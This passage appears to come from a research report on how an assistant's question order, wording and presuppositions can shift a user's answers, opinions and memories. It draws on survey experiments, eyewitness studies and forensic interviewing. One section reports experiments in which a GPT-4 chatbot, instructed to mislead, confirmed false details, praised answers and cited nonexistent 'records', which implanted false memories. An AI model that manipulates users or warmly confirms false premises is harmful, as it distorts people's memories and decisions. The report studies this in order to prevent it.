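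A much simpler account also passes the test, so passing it does not show that people's judgments follow quantum rules. Suppose people hold an opinion of each man, and a third of those whose two opinions differ change their second answer to match their first. The other two-thirds give different answers about the two men in either order, so the equality holds. Because more people trusted only Gore than trusted only Clinton, asking about Gore first leads more people to call both honest. With suitable starting opinions, this account fits the whole table to within chance. The equality does rule out a tendency to match answers that is stronger in one order than in the other.

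Wang and Busemeyer expect the equality to fail if anything other than the previous answer changes how people approach a question. In a poll about whether two baseball players should be eligible for the Hall of Fame, interviewers described each player's gambling scandal just before asking about him. The share of people who gave opposite answers about the two players was 34% in one order and 19% in the other. Wang and Busemeyer's explanation makes sense, but they gave it after the figures were public.

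Smith's tables show mixed results on the test. In the 1980 experiment on reporters, 10% gave opposite answers in one order and 12% in the other, a difference that chance could easily produce. On abortion, the figures were 38% and 29%, a gap of more than two standard errors. The abortion result would make sense if the question about birth defects changed what people thought the general question meant.

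Researchers also disagree about whether people repeat their answer when asked the same question again after a different one. Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues (2014) argue in *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* that people usually do, and that standard quantum models cannot account for both this and order effects. In *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?* (Busemeyer and Wang, 2017), 325 people answered one question, then a related one, then the original again. Busemeyer and Wang say the results support the prediction that the original answer becomes uncertain. If they are right, an assistant that has asked Ana several more questions should not assume that her first answer still stands.

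### Leading someone step by step

In a longer series of questions, people may also feel pressure to stay consistent. Someone who has stated a view tends to give later answers that fit it, perhaps to avoid looking foolish or because saying it has made it more convincing. In a 1986 episode of the British television comedy *Yes, Prime Minister*, Sir Humphrey, a senior civil servant, asks his colleague Bernard one series of questions that leads him to support national service and another that leads him to oppose it.

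Ipsos' *Yes Prime Minister, questionnaire design matters* describes how the polling company tried this on 2,158 British adults in February 2024, giving half of them each series. Brody (2024), in *Yes, Prime Minister, question order does matter*, reports the answers:

| Series in favour | Yes | Series against | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried about young people without jobs? | 52% | Worried about the danger of war? | 63% |
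| Worried about teenage crime? | 81% | Worried about the growth of armaments? | 73% |
| A lack of discipline in comprehensive schools? | 72% | A danger in giving young people guns and teaching them to kill? | 79% |
| Would young people welcome authority and leadership? | 59% | Wrong to force people to take up arms? | 79% |
| In favour of reintroducing national service? | 45% (38% no) | Opposed to reintroducing national service? | 48% (34% no) |

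Support was 45% after one series and 34% after the other. Supporters outnumbered opponents in the first group, and opponents outnumbered supporters in the second. But Ipsos kept Sir Humphrey's wording, so in the final question it asked one group whether they were in favour and the other whether they were opposed. In the experiments on false claims described earlier, the tendency to say yes produced a gap of 5 to 12 points by itself, so it could explain half or all of this 11-point difference. Ipsos also had no group that answered only the final question, so the poll cannot show whether both series had an effect.

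Many people resisted whatever pressure they felt. Of those asked the series of questions against national service, 79% said it was wrong to force people to take up arms, but only 48% then opposed national service. So at least 31% of everyone asked that series accepted the principle without drawing Sir Humphrey's conclusion from it.

A 1987 telephone survey in Chicago gives better evidence about principles. Everyone answered questions about the government's responsibilities and about economic individualism, one set before a question on welfare spending and the other after it. Smith divides people by how much they agreed that the government had these responsibilities. Among those who agreed most, 78% wanted more welfare spending if the responsibility questions came first, compared with 53% if the individualism questions did. Among those who agreed least, the figures were 52% and 42%.

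The effect was 26 points among people who held the principle, as we would expect if people feel pressure to be consistent. It was 10 points among the others, which suggests that thinking about the subject also mattered. Roger Tourangeau and colleagues studied the same survey and generally found no such difference between the groups, so this evidence is disputed.

Smith found in eight of ten experiments that the order effect depended on how people answered the earlier question. In one, interviewers asked about alienation, including whether the rich get richer and the poor get poorer, before asking about confidence in major companies. Confidence fell by 23 points among people in the middle of the alienation scale but, if anything, rose among the least alienated.

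### When someone argues back

Many people also give up an answer when pollsters follow it with a counterargument. In a 2017 poll, pollsters asked people whether all private health plans should have to cover maternity care. Supporters then heard that some people would pay for benefits they don't use, and 28% of them gave up their support. Opponents heard that, without the requirement, plans with maternity care would become unaffordable for some people who need it, and 43% of them gave up their opposition.

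An analysis of 138 such sets of questions in American polls from 1973 to 2018 found that, on average, 38% of people abandoned their first answer, either for the opposite one or for no answer. The share ranged from 2% to 86%. People abandoned their first answer more often if they had first favoured the proposal, had already heard other counterarguments, or were answering online. They did so less often on familiar subjects such as war and pensions, and when the original question came early in the survey. Reminding people of their earlier answer made no clear difference.

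The analysis compared different polls, so other differences between them may explain these patterns. The 38% also includes people who would have changed their answer without hearing an argument. Even so, the figure suggests that pressure to stay consistent is weak against an open challenge. A counterargument gives people a respectable reason to change their minds, whereas Sir Humphrey never tells Bernard that he has reached a point where he might disagree.

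An assistant could use this to help Ana reconsider a commitment she made too quickly. If she says that children should stay near their parents, it could ask, "Would you still think so if your father wanted you to go?" But it would need to challenge her just as readily when she leans towards going, because someone who hears counterarguments to only one side is likely to move towards the other.

### The same four questions in two orders

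Suppose the assistant asks Ana four questions before asking which way she is leaning. It could reasonably start with her values or with the job offer. The table shows how each conversation might go.

| Starting with her values | Starting with the job |
|---|---|
| "Should grown children live near a frail parent?" On the whole, yes. | "What would the new job make possible?" More interesting work, and some savings. |
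| "What does your father need from you?" Company, lifts to the hospital, and someone close by if he falls. | "Would you expect a brother to turn this job down?" No. He could visit and help pay for care. |
| "Would you expect a brother to turn this job down?" Yes, since children should live near a frail parent. | "What does your father need from you?" Company, and someone close by if he falls, who could be a carer. |
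| "What would the new job make possible?" More interesting work, though that seems minor compared with the rest. | "Should grown children live near a frail parent?" They should make sure that somebody looks after him. |

The conversation that starts with Ana's values tends to lead her to stay. She commits to a general rule before she has thought about what she would have to give up to follow it, applies it to her brother to be consistent, and then sees the job in contrast to her father's needs. When the conversation starts with the job, she tends to decide to go. She excuses her brother before she has stated any rule, finds it hard to be stricter with herself, and finally states a principle that fits what she has already said.

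The sampling model could predict the opposite. If the most recent subject is the easiest to recall, the conversation that ends with the job should make her more likely to go. The outcome depends on whether her early commitments or her latest thoughts influence her more, and these experiments don't show which matters more in a personal decision.

### Predictions for an assistant

An early commitment to a principle should affect users' later answers. To test this, researchers could survey people facing a choice like Ana's a week before they talk to an assistant, and ask whether they accept the principle among many other questions. The assistant would then ask a random half about the principle at the start of the conversation, and the other half only after they had said which way they were leaning. Among people who accepted the principle in the survey, those who restated it at the start should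 lean more towards staying than those asked later. If people who had rejected it moved towards staying just as much, the question probably worked mainly by reminding people of their parents rather than by committing them to the principle. If neither group moved, the prediction would be wrong.

Asking about the mirror-image case first should make people's answers to the two cases more alike. Suppose 60% of people say they ought to stay when asked about themselves first, and 35% say a brother ought to stay when asked about him first (these figures are invented). If people apply the same standard to both, then after answering about a brother, fewer than 60% should say they ought to stay, and after answering about themselves, more than 35% should say a brother ought to. More consistent answers are not necessarily better, because whichever case comes first sets the standard for the other. An assistant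 that always asked about the brother first would make many users more lenient towards themselves.

The QQ equality could help explain any difference. Researchers would compare the share of people who hold themselves and a brother to different standards in one question order with the share in the other. If the shares are about equal, people may be matching their second answer to their first. If they differ by much more than chance would produce, the question about the brother may have changed what Ana takes "should you stay?" to mean.

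## How large and how reliable are these effects, and do they survive high stakes?

In 1948, the order of two questions changed support for admitting Communist reporters by 36 percentage points. When researchers repeat the well-known experiments with large random samples, the effects usually reappear, but they are smaller and absent in some countries. An assistant's question would therefore probably change Ana's next answer less often than the 1948 result suggests.

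### Two order effects in twelve countries

Between 2013 and 2015, Stark and colleagues repeated two American question-order experiments in 12 countries with 25,640 people. In ten of the countries, they asked the 1947 pair of questions about whether unions and businesses may contribute to political campaigns. If a norm of evenhandedness causes the order effect, the effect should appear only where people already favour one group over the other. The table shows which group people favoured when asked about it first, and the change in support, in percentage points, when the same question came second.

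| Country | Favoured party | Change for businesses | Change for unions |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Unions | +6.1 | −5.6 |
| Canada | Unions | +5.9 | −5.4 |
| United Kingdom | Unions | +5.2 | −2.0 |
| Netherlands | Unions | +4.2 | +1.0 |
| Denmark | Businesses | +1.7 | +5.2 |
| Taiwan | Businesses | −1.4 | +5.2 |
| Iceland | Businesses | +4.3 | −0.1 |
| Germany, Norway, Sweden | Neither | −2.5 to +2.9 | −2.2 to +1.7 |

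In six of the seven countries with a favourite, the less favoured party gained 4 to 6 points. The United States and Canada were the only countries where the favoured party also lost a clear amount. In Iceland, by contrast, the party that gained was the one people already preferred. Where people had no favourite, none of the changes was larger than chance could produce.

In the other experiment, respondents answered a question about abortion for a married woman who wants no more children, either before or after one about abortion when a birth defect is likely. The usual explanations, contrast and subtraction, apply only if people find the birth defect a more compelling reason. They did in 11 of the 14 samples, and in ten of those, support for the married woman was lower when her question came second. The difference ranged from 5.5 points in one American sample, where it was only marginally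 significant, to about 21 in both German ones. Japan was the exception, perhaps because its interviews were face to face or because the translated question asked whether abortion was "OK" instead of whether it should be legal.

The effect also appeared in Denmark, Norway and Sweden, where contrast would not be expected because people accepted the two reasons about equally. Support for the married woman still fell by 9.9, 10.7 and 3.4 points. Stark and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no question may be too coarse to show a difference in how people see the two reasons, since someone can say yes to both while finding one much stronger. But the countries with the widest gap in acceptance between the two reasons did not have larger order effects, which is hard to explain if contrast is the cause. The abortion effect is therefore well established, but its mechanism is not, so nobody can say which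 pairs of questions about Ana's father and her job would behave the same way.

The Many Labs project had earlier repeated the experiment on reporters, usually with North Korea as the Communist country. The effect was clear in the combined data but statistically significant in only 36% of the samples. Stark and colleagues point out that 28 of the 36 samples had fewer than 150 people. With 75 people in each half of the sample, a true effect of 16 points would reach significance only about half the time, so most of the nonsignificant results are weak evidence against the effect.

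### A word that matters in some countries

In 1974, Schuman and Presser asked Americans about a person who wanted to make a speech against churches and religion. Some heard "should he be allowed to speak" and others "should he be allowed the freedom to speak". The decision was the same in both versions, but adding "the freedom" raised support from 65.8% to 71.7%.

Silber and colleagues repeated this with 23,370 people in 11 countries. Mentioning freedom added 2.8 points in the United States, 3.5 in Canada, 4.1 in the Netherlands, 5.8 in Taiwan, and 4.3 and 8.0 in two German samples. In France, the United Kingdom, Iceland, Denmark, Sweden and Norway, the changes ranged from −0.9 to 1.9 points, which chance could explain.

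They argue that the word has an effect only where people prize freedom. For eight of the countries, they had data from a European survey that asked people how much they resembled someone who "likes to be free and not depend on others", and the wording effect was larger where more people said they did. The effect also averaged 3.8 points in the six countries whose national anthems mention freedom, compared with 0.2 points in the other five.

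The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Eight or eleven countries are too few for a firm comparison, and an anthem is only a rough indicator of what people value. France counts as a country without the word, although its motto begins with liberty. The evidence that the effect varies between countries is stronger, and this variation matters for any developer who tests a question on users in one country and then uses it everywhere. For example, "Would you feel free to leave?" may influence only people who prize independence.

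The American effect was half its 1974 size, possibly because few people were left to persuade rather than because the word had become less persuasive. By the time of the new surveys, 94% of one American sample and 82% of the other would allow the speech without any mention of freedom. Among those who would otherwise have refused, mentioning freedom persuaded about 17% in 1974 and roughly 33% and 21% in the new samples.

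### Why the famous examples mislead

The American results from both projects can be set beside the originals:

| Experiment | Original effect | American repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions by businesses | 10.3 points (1947) | 6.1 |
| Contributions by unions | 6.9 points (1947) | 5.6 |
| Abortion, no more children | 12.6 points (1979) | 10.2 and 5.5 |
| "Freedom" to speak | 5.9 points (1974) | 2.1 and 3.8 |

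All six repeats found a smaller effect than the original. Opinions and interview methods have changed since then, but we should expect some shrinkage anyway, because experiments become textbook examples when their results are striking.

Suppose researchers run 100 experiments on wording, each with a true effect of 4 points and a standard error of 3. An experiment reaches statistical significance only if it happens to show a gap of about 6 points or more. About 27 of them will, and their average gap will be nearly 8 points. If journals publish only those 27, readers will think wording matters about twice as much as it does. If a textbook then reports only the three largest gaps, its readers will overestimate the effect even more.

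Chen, MacInnis and colleagues (2021), in *Public opinion on climate change in the USA*, avoid this problem by reporting all 110 experiments in five telephone surveys, which reached 4,414 people between 2012 and 2018. The surveys varied question wording and order as a precaution against bias, so nobody chose the changes because they seemed likely to affect answers.

Some experiments ran more than once, which gave 144 tests. Of these, 31 (22%) were statistically significant, whereas chance alone would produce about seven. After correction for the number of tests, 10 to 13 (7% to 9%) remained significant. In the 14 experiments where question order had a significant effect, answers changed by 6 points on average.

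A few changes had much larger effects. When interviewers said that economists expected a cap-and-trade system to lead companies to the cheapest way of cutting emissions, support fell from 62% to 49%, though the researchers had thought the sentence might raise it. Relabelling two points on a five-point scale, from "quite a bit" to "a lot" and from "some" to "a moderate amount", raised the share choosing "a little" by 9 to 14 points. But adding the word "slowly" to a question about rising temperatures made no clear difference. A warning that the proposed policies would raise prices also made no clear difference in any of nine experiments.

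Chen and colleagues conclude that such changes rarely alter opinions on climate much. Their data support this for large effects but are less informative about small ones. By their calculation, only about half the experiments had more than an 80% chance of detecting what statisticians call a small effect, which is a gap of 10 points on an evenly split yes-or-no question. A survey of 800 people would miss a true gap of 5 points about seven times in ten. So the 78% of tests that detected no effect could include many real effects large enough to matter for a system with millions of users.

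### Who is affected?

Pollsters have long assumed that question wording has little effect on strong opinions. Stanley Payne wrote in 1951 that people who feel strongly should give about the same answers even if the question is heavily loaded. The climate results fit this assumption, since American opinion on the subject has been stable for two decades, but they don't compare people with strong and weak views.

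Jon Krosnick and Howard Schuman made that comparison in 1988, across many experiments on wording and order. People who felt intensely about an issue, thought it important or were certain of their view were mostly as susceptible as everyone else. The main exception was that people with weaker feelings were more likely to choose a middle answer when one was offered. This general lack of difference counts against the idea that Ana is safe because she cares. It fits better with the experiments by Tourangeau and colleagues described earlier, in which people who cared about an issue were affected if they also had mixed feelings about it.

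Education seems to do little to reduce these effects. Stark and colleagues ran 100 tests of whether education changed the size of an order effect within a country, and five were significant, the number expected by chance. When they combined all the countries, the abortion effect was slightly weaker among better-educated people. In the countries where "freedom" had an effect, that effect was about 3 points smaller among the highly educated, perhaps because they had already thought of free speech without the prompt. In the climate surveys, 10 of the 144 tests found an effect only among people who had not been to college, and hardly any found one only among people who had. Political party made a difference in 24 tests, but in no consistent direction.

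Knowledge of a subject doesn't guarantee consistent answers either. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers for forecasts. Some gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence", when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Others gave dates for "full automation of labour", when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply. If machines can do every task, they can presumably do every occupation, so the second date should be no later than the first. Yet the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116.

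The 69-year gap may be partly an order effect. Researchers considered several occupations, and named one they thought would be among the last to be automated, before they gave a date for full automation. People who have just pictured a surgeon at work may find it harder to imagine a machine doing everything. The word "occupation" may also bring to mind laws and customs that "task" does not, even though both questions were about what is possible, not what society would adopt. The researchers knew far more about AI than most people, but probably few of them had a settled date in mind.

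### When something depends on the answer

A careless answer to a pollster usually has no consequences for the person giving it. Ana may move house as a result of hers, so she has a reason to think longer, and the sampling model implies that a single question has less influence when more considerations come to mind. But question effects could still be large, because people often bring an assistant the decisions they feel most torn about, and they get little practice at decisions such as moving or marrying.

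Evidence on political framing suggests that it influences what people say more than what they do. Framing means describing an issue to stress one side of it, such as by presenting a rally as a matter of free speech or of public safety. *Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined 138 experiments and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour. Effects were also small in more realistic studies where people encountered competing frames.

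Framing therefore seems to affect attitudes more than most of the changes in the climate surveys did. This makes sense, because a frame usually supplies an argument and reordering two questions does not. The result for competing frames also supports asking Ana about both the job and her father. It is less clear how the result for behaviour applies to her, because a political attitude is only one of many things that decide whether someone votes or donates, whereas her conclusion about moving leads directly to accepting or refusing the offer.

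Experiments on pay come closer to a personal stake. Employers can describe the same bonus as a reward for reaching a target or as money workers will lose if they miss it. In a meta-analysis, the loss version raised productivity by 0.33 standard deviations in laboratory experiments and by only 0.02 in real workplaces. Part of this gap may come from inflated laboratory figures rather than from the higher stakes of real wages. There were signs that laboratory studies with weak results had gone unpublished, and a new laboratory experiment with a better design found an effect of 0.12.

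Elections have consequences too, though a single vote rarely decides one. In a survey experiment where nothing depended on the answers, Craig Burnett and Vladimir Kogan found that the wording of a ballot measure changed support for it, but much less among people who had also seen campaign information. California's real ballots provide a better test because the state draws lots for the order of candidates' names. Daniel Ho and Kosuke Imai studied its statewide elections from 1978 to 2002. In general elections, being listed first helped only minor-party candidates and those for nonpartisan offices. In primaries, where voters can't use party labels to tell the candidates apart, it helped everyone.

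So order can affect real choices when people have little else to go on. Ana has plenty of information about her father and her job, but she has no rule for weighing them and nothing like a party label to supply one.

In one study of people who were about to use AI systems, question order had no significant overall effect. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed the answers of 1,396 people who had rated, from 0 to 100, how important it was that an AI's responses be factual, creative, safe and so on. Each person saw the items in a random order. An item's position changed its average rating by at most 1.4 points, and with so many people, an average shift of more than about 3 points is unlikely.

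This is reassuring about long lists of abstract priorities, but it tests only the effect of an item's position, not which items came before it. If "safe" scored higher after "factual" and lower after "creative", the two shifts could cancel out. People also had no reason to trade one quality against another, since they could rate everything highly, and most qualities did score highly, whereas Ana can't both take the job and stay. In the same data, adding people's priorities to a statistical model did not detectably improve its predictions of which AI responses they would prefer, which is another reason not to equate a stated priority with a choice.

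### What five points would mean

Suppose 50% of people in Ana's position lean towards moving when the assistant asks about the job first, and 45% do when it asks about the father first. The order then decides the answer for at least one person in 20, and may make no difference to the rest. If the whole effect falls on the fifth of people who are most torn, the effect among them is 25 percentage points.

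Ana can still recover from a small push. She will probably talk to her father and some friends before she replies to the company, and they will raise things that the assistant didn't. The risk is greater if she turns down the job that evening, or if she repeats the assistant's framing to everyone she consults.

Small effects add up when a system has very many users. If a million people a year brought such a decision to an assistant that always asked about the parent first, 50,000 fewer would lean towards moving than if it always asked about the job first. If just one in ten of those 50,000 decided differently as a result, 5,000 people would stay who would otherwise have moved. An assistant that always uses the same order pushes everyone in the same direction, while the influences of friends and relatives partly cancel out because they ask different questions in different orders.

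Choosing the first question at random would remove the overall push, but at least 50,000 of the million would still lean one way or the other because of which question they got first. To help them, the assistant would have to make the order matter less, perhaps by returning to the first subject after discussing the second and asking whether anything has changed.

The survey evidence predicts that reordering or rewording one question will usually change users' answers by a few percentage points, and their final decisions by less. To test the prediction about decisions, researchers would have to randomise the assistant's questions and follow people until they accepted or refused the job, which would take a very large sample. If the final decisions differed between the groups as much as the answers did, that would mean the high stakes had not reduced the effect.

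## Can questions change memories, and how do forensic interviewers avoid it?

When Ana mentions that her father fell last winter, the assistant might ask, "How long was he lying there before someone found him?" She never said he lay there, and a neighbour may have helped him up at once. Loaded words in opinion questions changed people's answers to those questions. Experiments on eyewitnesses suggest that a question like the assistant's could also change what Ana says about the fall a week later, when she may be considering it in deciding whether to move.

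### "Smashed" and "hit"

Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed 45 students seven short films of car crashes and asked how fast the cars were going. Only the verb in the question varied. Students asked about cars that "smashed into" each other estimated 40.8 miles per hour on average, compared with 34.0 for "hit" and 31.8 for "contacted". The students were poor judges of speed, so the verb could easily influence their estimates. On average, they estimated 37.7 miles per hour for a crash staged at 20, and 39.7 and 36.1 for two staged at 40.

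In a second experiment, 150 students watched a film of a car crash. Fifty then answered a question about the cars' speed that used the word "smashed", fifty answered the same question with "hit" instead, and fifty got no question about speed. A week later, all of them answered new questions, including "Did you see any broken glass?" The film showed none, but 32% of the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 14% of the "hit" group and 12% of the group not asked about speed.

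The word "smashed" exaggerates a real crash, but Loftus (1975), in *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report*, asked about things that were not in the film. Half of 150 students estimated how fast a white sports car was going "when it passed the barn", though the film showed no barn, and the other half estimated its speed along the country road. A week later, 17.3% of the first group said they had seen a barn, compared with 2.7% of the second.

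Loftus also tested whether the word "barn" alone was enough to cause this, without the presupposition. She showed another 150 students a film taken from inside a car. One group then answered questions that presupposed five things that weren't in the film, such as "Did you see the children getting on the school bus?" A second group answered direct questions about the same things ("Did you see a school bus in the film?"), and a third answered only unrelated questions. The table shows how many students in each group said a week later that they had seen each thing.

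| Absent from the film | Unrelated questions | Direct question | Presupposing question |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bus | 6% | 12% | 26% |
| Truck at the start | 0% | 8% | 22% |
| Centre line on the road | 8% | 14% | 26% |
| Woman pushing the carriage (it was a man) | 26% | 36% | 54% |
| Barn | 2% | 8% | 18% |
| Average | 8.4% | 15.6% | 29.2% |

Asking directly whether the object was there may have had a small effect, but the difference from asking unrelated questions was not statistically significant. Questions that took the object for granted clearly had a larger effect. Someone who hears "Did you see a school bus?" has to consider whether there was one, while the question about the children draws attention to them, so the listener doesn't consider whether the bus was there.

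Questions that presupposed something true also affected what people reported. In another film, a car ran a stop sign, and 53% of students whose earlier question mentioned the sign later said they had seen it, compared with 35% of the other students. So a question can help someone report a real detail, but the person's later answer wouldn't show whether the detail mentioned in the question was real or false.

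### Does the memory change, or only the report?

Loftus and Palmer considered two explanations for the speed estimates. The verb may have changed only the report, as when a student unsure whether to say 30 or 40 chooses 40 because "smashed" sounds fast. Or the verb may have changed the memory, so that the student recalls a worse crash. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers asked about broken glass a week later, since a student who had only adjusted a number should have no reason to report seeing glass.

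The glass result suggests that the question changed students' memories, but it isn't conclusive. Students who had given a higher speed might have assumed that a fast crash would break glass. Loftus and Palmer checked this by comparing students who had given similar speeds, and the "smashed" group still reported glass more often, by about 12 percentage points on average. But students might also have remembered the word "smashed" and inferred the glass from it, which this check can't rule out.

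A third possibility lies between these two. Most students probably never noticed whether there was a barn, so they had no memory for the question to overwrite. A week later they remembered something about a barn and took it for part of the film. Psychologists call this a source-monitoring error, in which a person remembers information but forgets where it came from. Loftus and Palmer's theory allows for this, because they propose that what people saw and what they were told merge until they can't tell which details came from where.

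Dodd and Bradshaw started from the idea that people treat a presupposition as fact when it might be true and they can't check it. In their experiment with the defendant's lawyer, described earlier, misleading questions didn't have their usual effect when they supposedly came from the lawyer, who had a reason to mislead. If hearing the words were enough to alter a memory, the lawyer's questions should have done it too. People seem to have to accept the presupposition first, though the result doesn't show whether sceptical people kept it out of their memories or only out of their answers.

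The distinction matters less for Ana's decision than for the theory. If she comes to believe that her father lay on the floor for an hour, that will affect how she weighs the move, whichever process produced the belief. The distinction would matter for correcting the error. If she has only confused the source, the assistant could ask, "Do you remember that yourself, or did I bring it up?" and she might be able to tell.

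### A chatbot that questions witnesses

In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had a language model ask the same kind of questions. Two hundred people watched a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery in a shop. The researchers then randomly assigned them to four groups of 50. One group got no questions at this stage. The other three answered the same 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained false details, such as that the robbers arrived by car (they walked) or that one had a tattoo. One of these groups used an online form, another used a scripted chatbot that moved to the next question whatever people replied, and the third used a GPT-4 chatbot that commented on each answer.

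Everyone then said whether they had seen various things in the film, including the five false details, and 194 of them did so again a week later. The table shows the average share of the five false details that people said they had seen.

| Group | Straight afterwards | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

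Immediately afterwards, the GPT-4 chatbot produced clearly more false memories than either the form or the scripted chatbot. Chan and colleagues stress that its effect was just as large a week later, but by then the other groups had partly caught up, and the gap between GPT-4 and the form had halved to about 8 points. With so few people, that gap is compatible with a true difference of roughly zero to 16 points. The clearest lasting result is that people who had used the GPT-4 chatbot accepted more false details, and were more confident about them, than people who had not been questioned.

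The form group also roughly repeats Loftus's experiment. After a week, it accepted 29.2% of the false details, the same figure as in 1975, but people who had not been questioned accepted 20.4%, up from 8.4%. The effect of the misleading questions therefore fell from 21 points to about 9 and was no longer statistically significant. This may be partly because the follow-up questions straight after the film mentioned the car and the tattoo to everybody. The immediate results, which those mentions could not yet have affected, do support Loftus, but she is one of the researchers on the chatbot study, so it isn't an independent check.

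Other studies have used stronger suggestion to try to make people remember a whole childhood event that never took place. In Loftus's best-known study of this kind, 25% of people reported a false memory of getting lost in a shopping mall, and a recent repeat found 35%. Chan and colleagues also cite a combined analysis of eight such studies, with 423 people, in which 30.4% formed a false memory. The share was 46.1% when the suggestion included facts about the person's own life and asked them to imagine the event, without showing a photograph. A conversation with an assistant about Ana's childhood could easily have all of these features, but these experiments set out to persuade people, and one careless question would have much less effect.

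### Why the chatbot did more than the form

The scripted chatbot and the form asked identical questions and had similar effects, so the chat window alone probably wasn't responsible. The GPT-4 chatbot also commented on people's answers. Its instructions told it to treat the false answer as correct, using phrases such as "in line with the evidence", and usually to add detail. When one person agreed that there had been a camera where the robbers left their car, the chatbot confirmed it, speculated that the camera had filmed the vehicle and praised the person's attention to detail. By then the person had encountered the imaginary car several times, and a source that seemed to know the facts had apparently confirmed it.

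The chatbot also pushed back when people resisted. When one person wasn't sure that any robber had a tattoo, it replied that this did not match "the records we have", but that a tattoo would have been easy to miss. The person later reported having seen the tattoo. Participants believed they were talking to a police chatbot, which made the mention of records plausible. However, people who rated the AI as more trustworthy were not clearly more likely to form false memories.

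These results come from one deliberately misleading prompt and from GPT-4, a 2023 model that much more capable ones have since replaced. An ordinary assistant has no instructions to deceive Ana, but it could have a similar effect by accident if it asks a question that contains a wrong assumption and then agrees warmly with whatever she replies.

A later experiment found a similar effect. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) had 180 people read an article. Some then read an honest or misleading summary of it, some discussed it with an honest or misleading chatbot, and some did neither. The misleading summary increased false memories, and the misleading chatbot increased them significantly more. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* notes that the study tested only immediate recall of material that didn't matter personally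 to the participants. Loftus was also involved in this study.

None of these experiments shows how much of the effect came from the false question and how much from the confirmation. Researchers could find out by having people watch a film in which a daughter and her father discuss his recent fall and her plan to move. They would use a film because planting a false memory of a real parent's fall would be wrong. An assistant would ask a random third of the viewers to describe the fall. It would ask another third how long he lay on the floor, although the film doesn't show him lying there, and simply thank them for their answer. It would ask the final third the same misleading question, then confirm their answer and elaborate on it.

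A week later, all participants would say what happened, where they learned each detail, and whether the daughter should go. Existing research predicts that the false detail will appear most often in the group that got confirmation, less often in the group that was only thanked, and least often among those who described the fall in their own words. If the two misleading versions produced the false detail equally often, confirmation would not explain the GPT-4 result. People's answers about where they learned the detail would also help show whether they had confused its source.

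### How forensic interviewers question children

Police and social workers faced this problem long before chatbots did. In several notorious investigations of child abuse, interviewers' suggestive questions contaminated what the children said. In response, researchers at the US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development (NICHD) wrote a structured script, the NICHD protocol, which Lamb, Orbach and colleagues (2007), in *A structured forensic interview protocol improves the quality and informativeness*, describe. It goes through these steps:

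1. Ground rules. The interviewer explains that the child should describe only things that really happened, can say "I don't know", "I don't remember" or "I don't understand", and should correct any mistakes the interviewer makes.
2. Practice narrative. After some friendly conversation, the child describes a recent neutral event in detail. This gives the child practice in answering open questions and shows how much detail the interviewer wants.
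3. Open invitations. The interviewer raises the subject under investigation with prompts that are as open as possible. If the child reports something, the interviewer says, "Tell me everything that happened," and follows up with "Then what happened?"
4. Cued invitations. The interviewer goes back to something the child said and asks for more, as in "You mentioned a car. Tell me everything about that."
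5. Focused questions. Once the open prompts have run out, the interviewer asks who, when or where about details the child has mentioned. Yes-or-no questions about anything new come last, and only if something essential is missing.

Interviewers avoid suggestive questions throughout the interview. The order of questions is based on the difference between recall and recognition. "Tell me what happened" makes children search their memories, while "Did he have a hat?" gives them a detail to accept or reject. Small changes in wording can turn one kind of question into the other. The National Institute of Justice, a US government research agency, contrasts "Where were his clothes?" with "Were his clothes on the floor?" The second question supplies a place the child may never have thought of.

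A child who gets no encouragement may say very little, so the protocols also tell interviewers to be supportive. According to *International perspective on guidelines and policies for child custody*, a comparison of official guidance, this support should be "non-contingent", meaning it doesn't depend on what the child says. An interviewer can thank a child for trying hard but not for naming a suspect. More than a third of suspected victims still reported nothing in formal interviews, so a revised version of the protocol places more emphasis on building trust. *Assessing the Individual Interviewer Rapport-Building and Supportive Techniques of the R-NICHD Protocol* cites several studies in which more children disclosed abuse under the revised version.

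### What happens in real interviews

Lamb and colleagues reviewed field studies from four countries. When interviewers followed the protocol, they used at least three times as many open prompts as in comparable interviews without it, and about half as many suggestive questions and questions that offered the child an answer. About half of the relevant details came from free recall, even among children aged four to six. The National Institute of Justice reports that children also gave more detail, but about a quarter of the details came from the riskier questions.

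The studies provide less evidence about accuracy, because investigators seldom know what happened. The belief that the extra details are more accurate rests mainly on laboratory experiments and on the few real cases that researchers could check. Many of the field studies also matched cases instead of assigning them at random. In Britain, for example, *Use of a structured investigative protocol enhances the quality of investigative interviews* (Lamb, Sternberg and colleagues, 2009) compared 50 children interviewed with the protocol to 50 similar children interviewed without it.

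It is hard to get interviewers to follow this advice. *The Effects of Intensive Training and Ongoing Supervision* compared 96 interviews by 21 experienced interviewers before training with 96 by the same interviewers afterwards. Workshops on the principles hardly changed how many open prompts they used. Interviewers improved when they practised with the full script and kept meeting to review their recordings. In the six months after supervision stopped, trained interviewers in a related study used fewer open prompts and turned to focused questions sooner.

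Instructions alone also did little to make an early language model ask open questions. Sun, Pang and colleagues (2025) told ChatGPT-3.5 and untrained students to "always use open questions", then had one or the other interview each of 78 children about a short film (*Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers*). Only one of the model's 435 questions was fully open, and 63% were closed. The students did little better, with 3% open and 58% closed. The experiment dates from 2023, and newer models may follow such an instruction better. A later section looks at what they ask without one.

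### Which rules would help Ana?

The protocol protects the child's account of what did or didn't happen. Each detail the interviewer supplies makes that account less useful as evidence. Whether Ana will be happier in the new city isn't something she can remember, so a question that makes her see the move differently hasn't spoiled an original answer.

Some of what she says is a record of past events, though, such as her father's fall, the promise to her mother and her last visit, and she will reason from them. An assistant that asks about these events should be as careful as a forensic interviewer and avoid questions like "How long was he lying there?"

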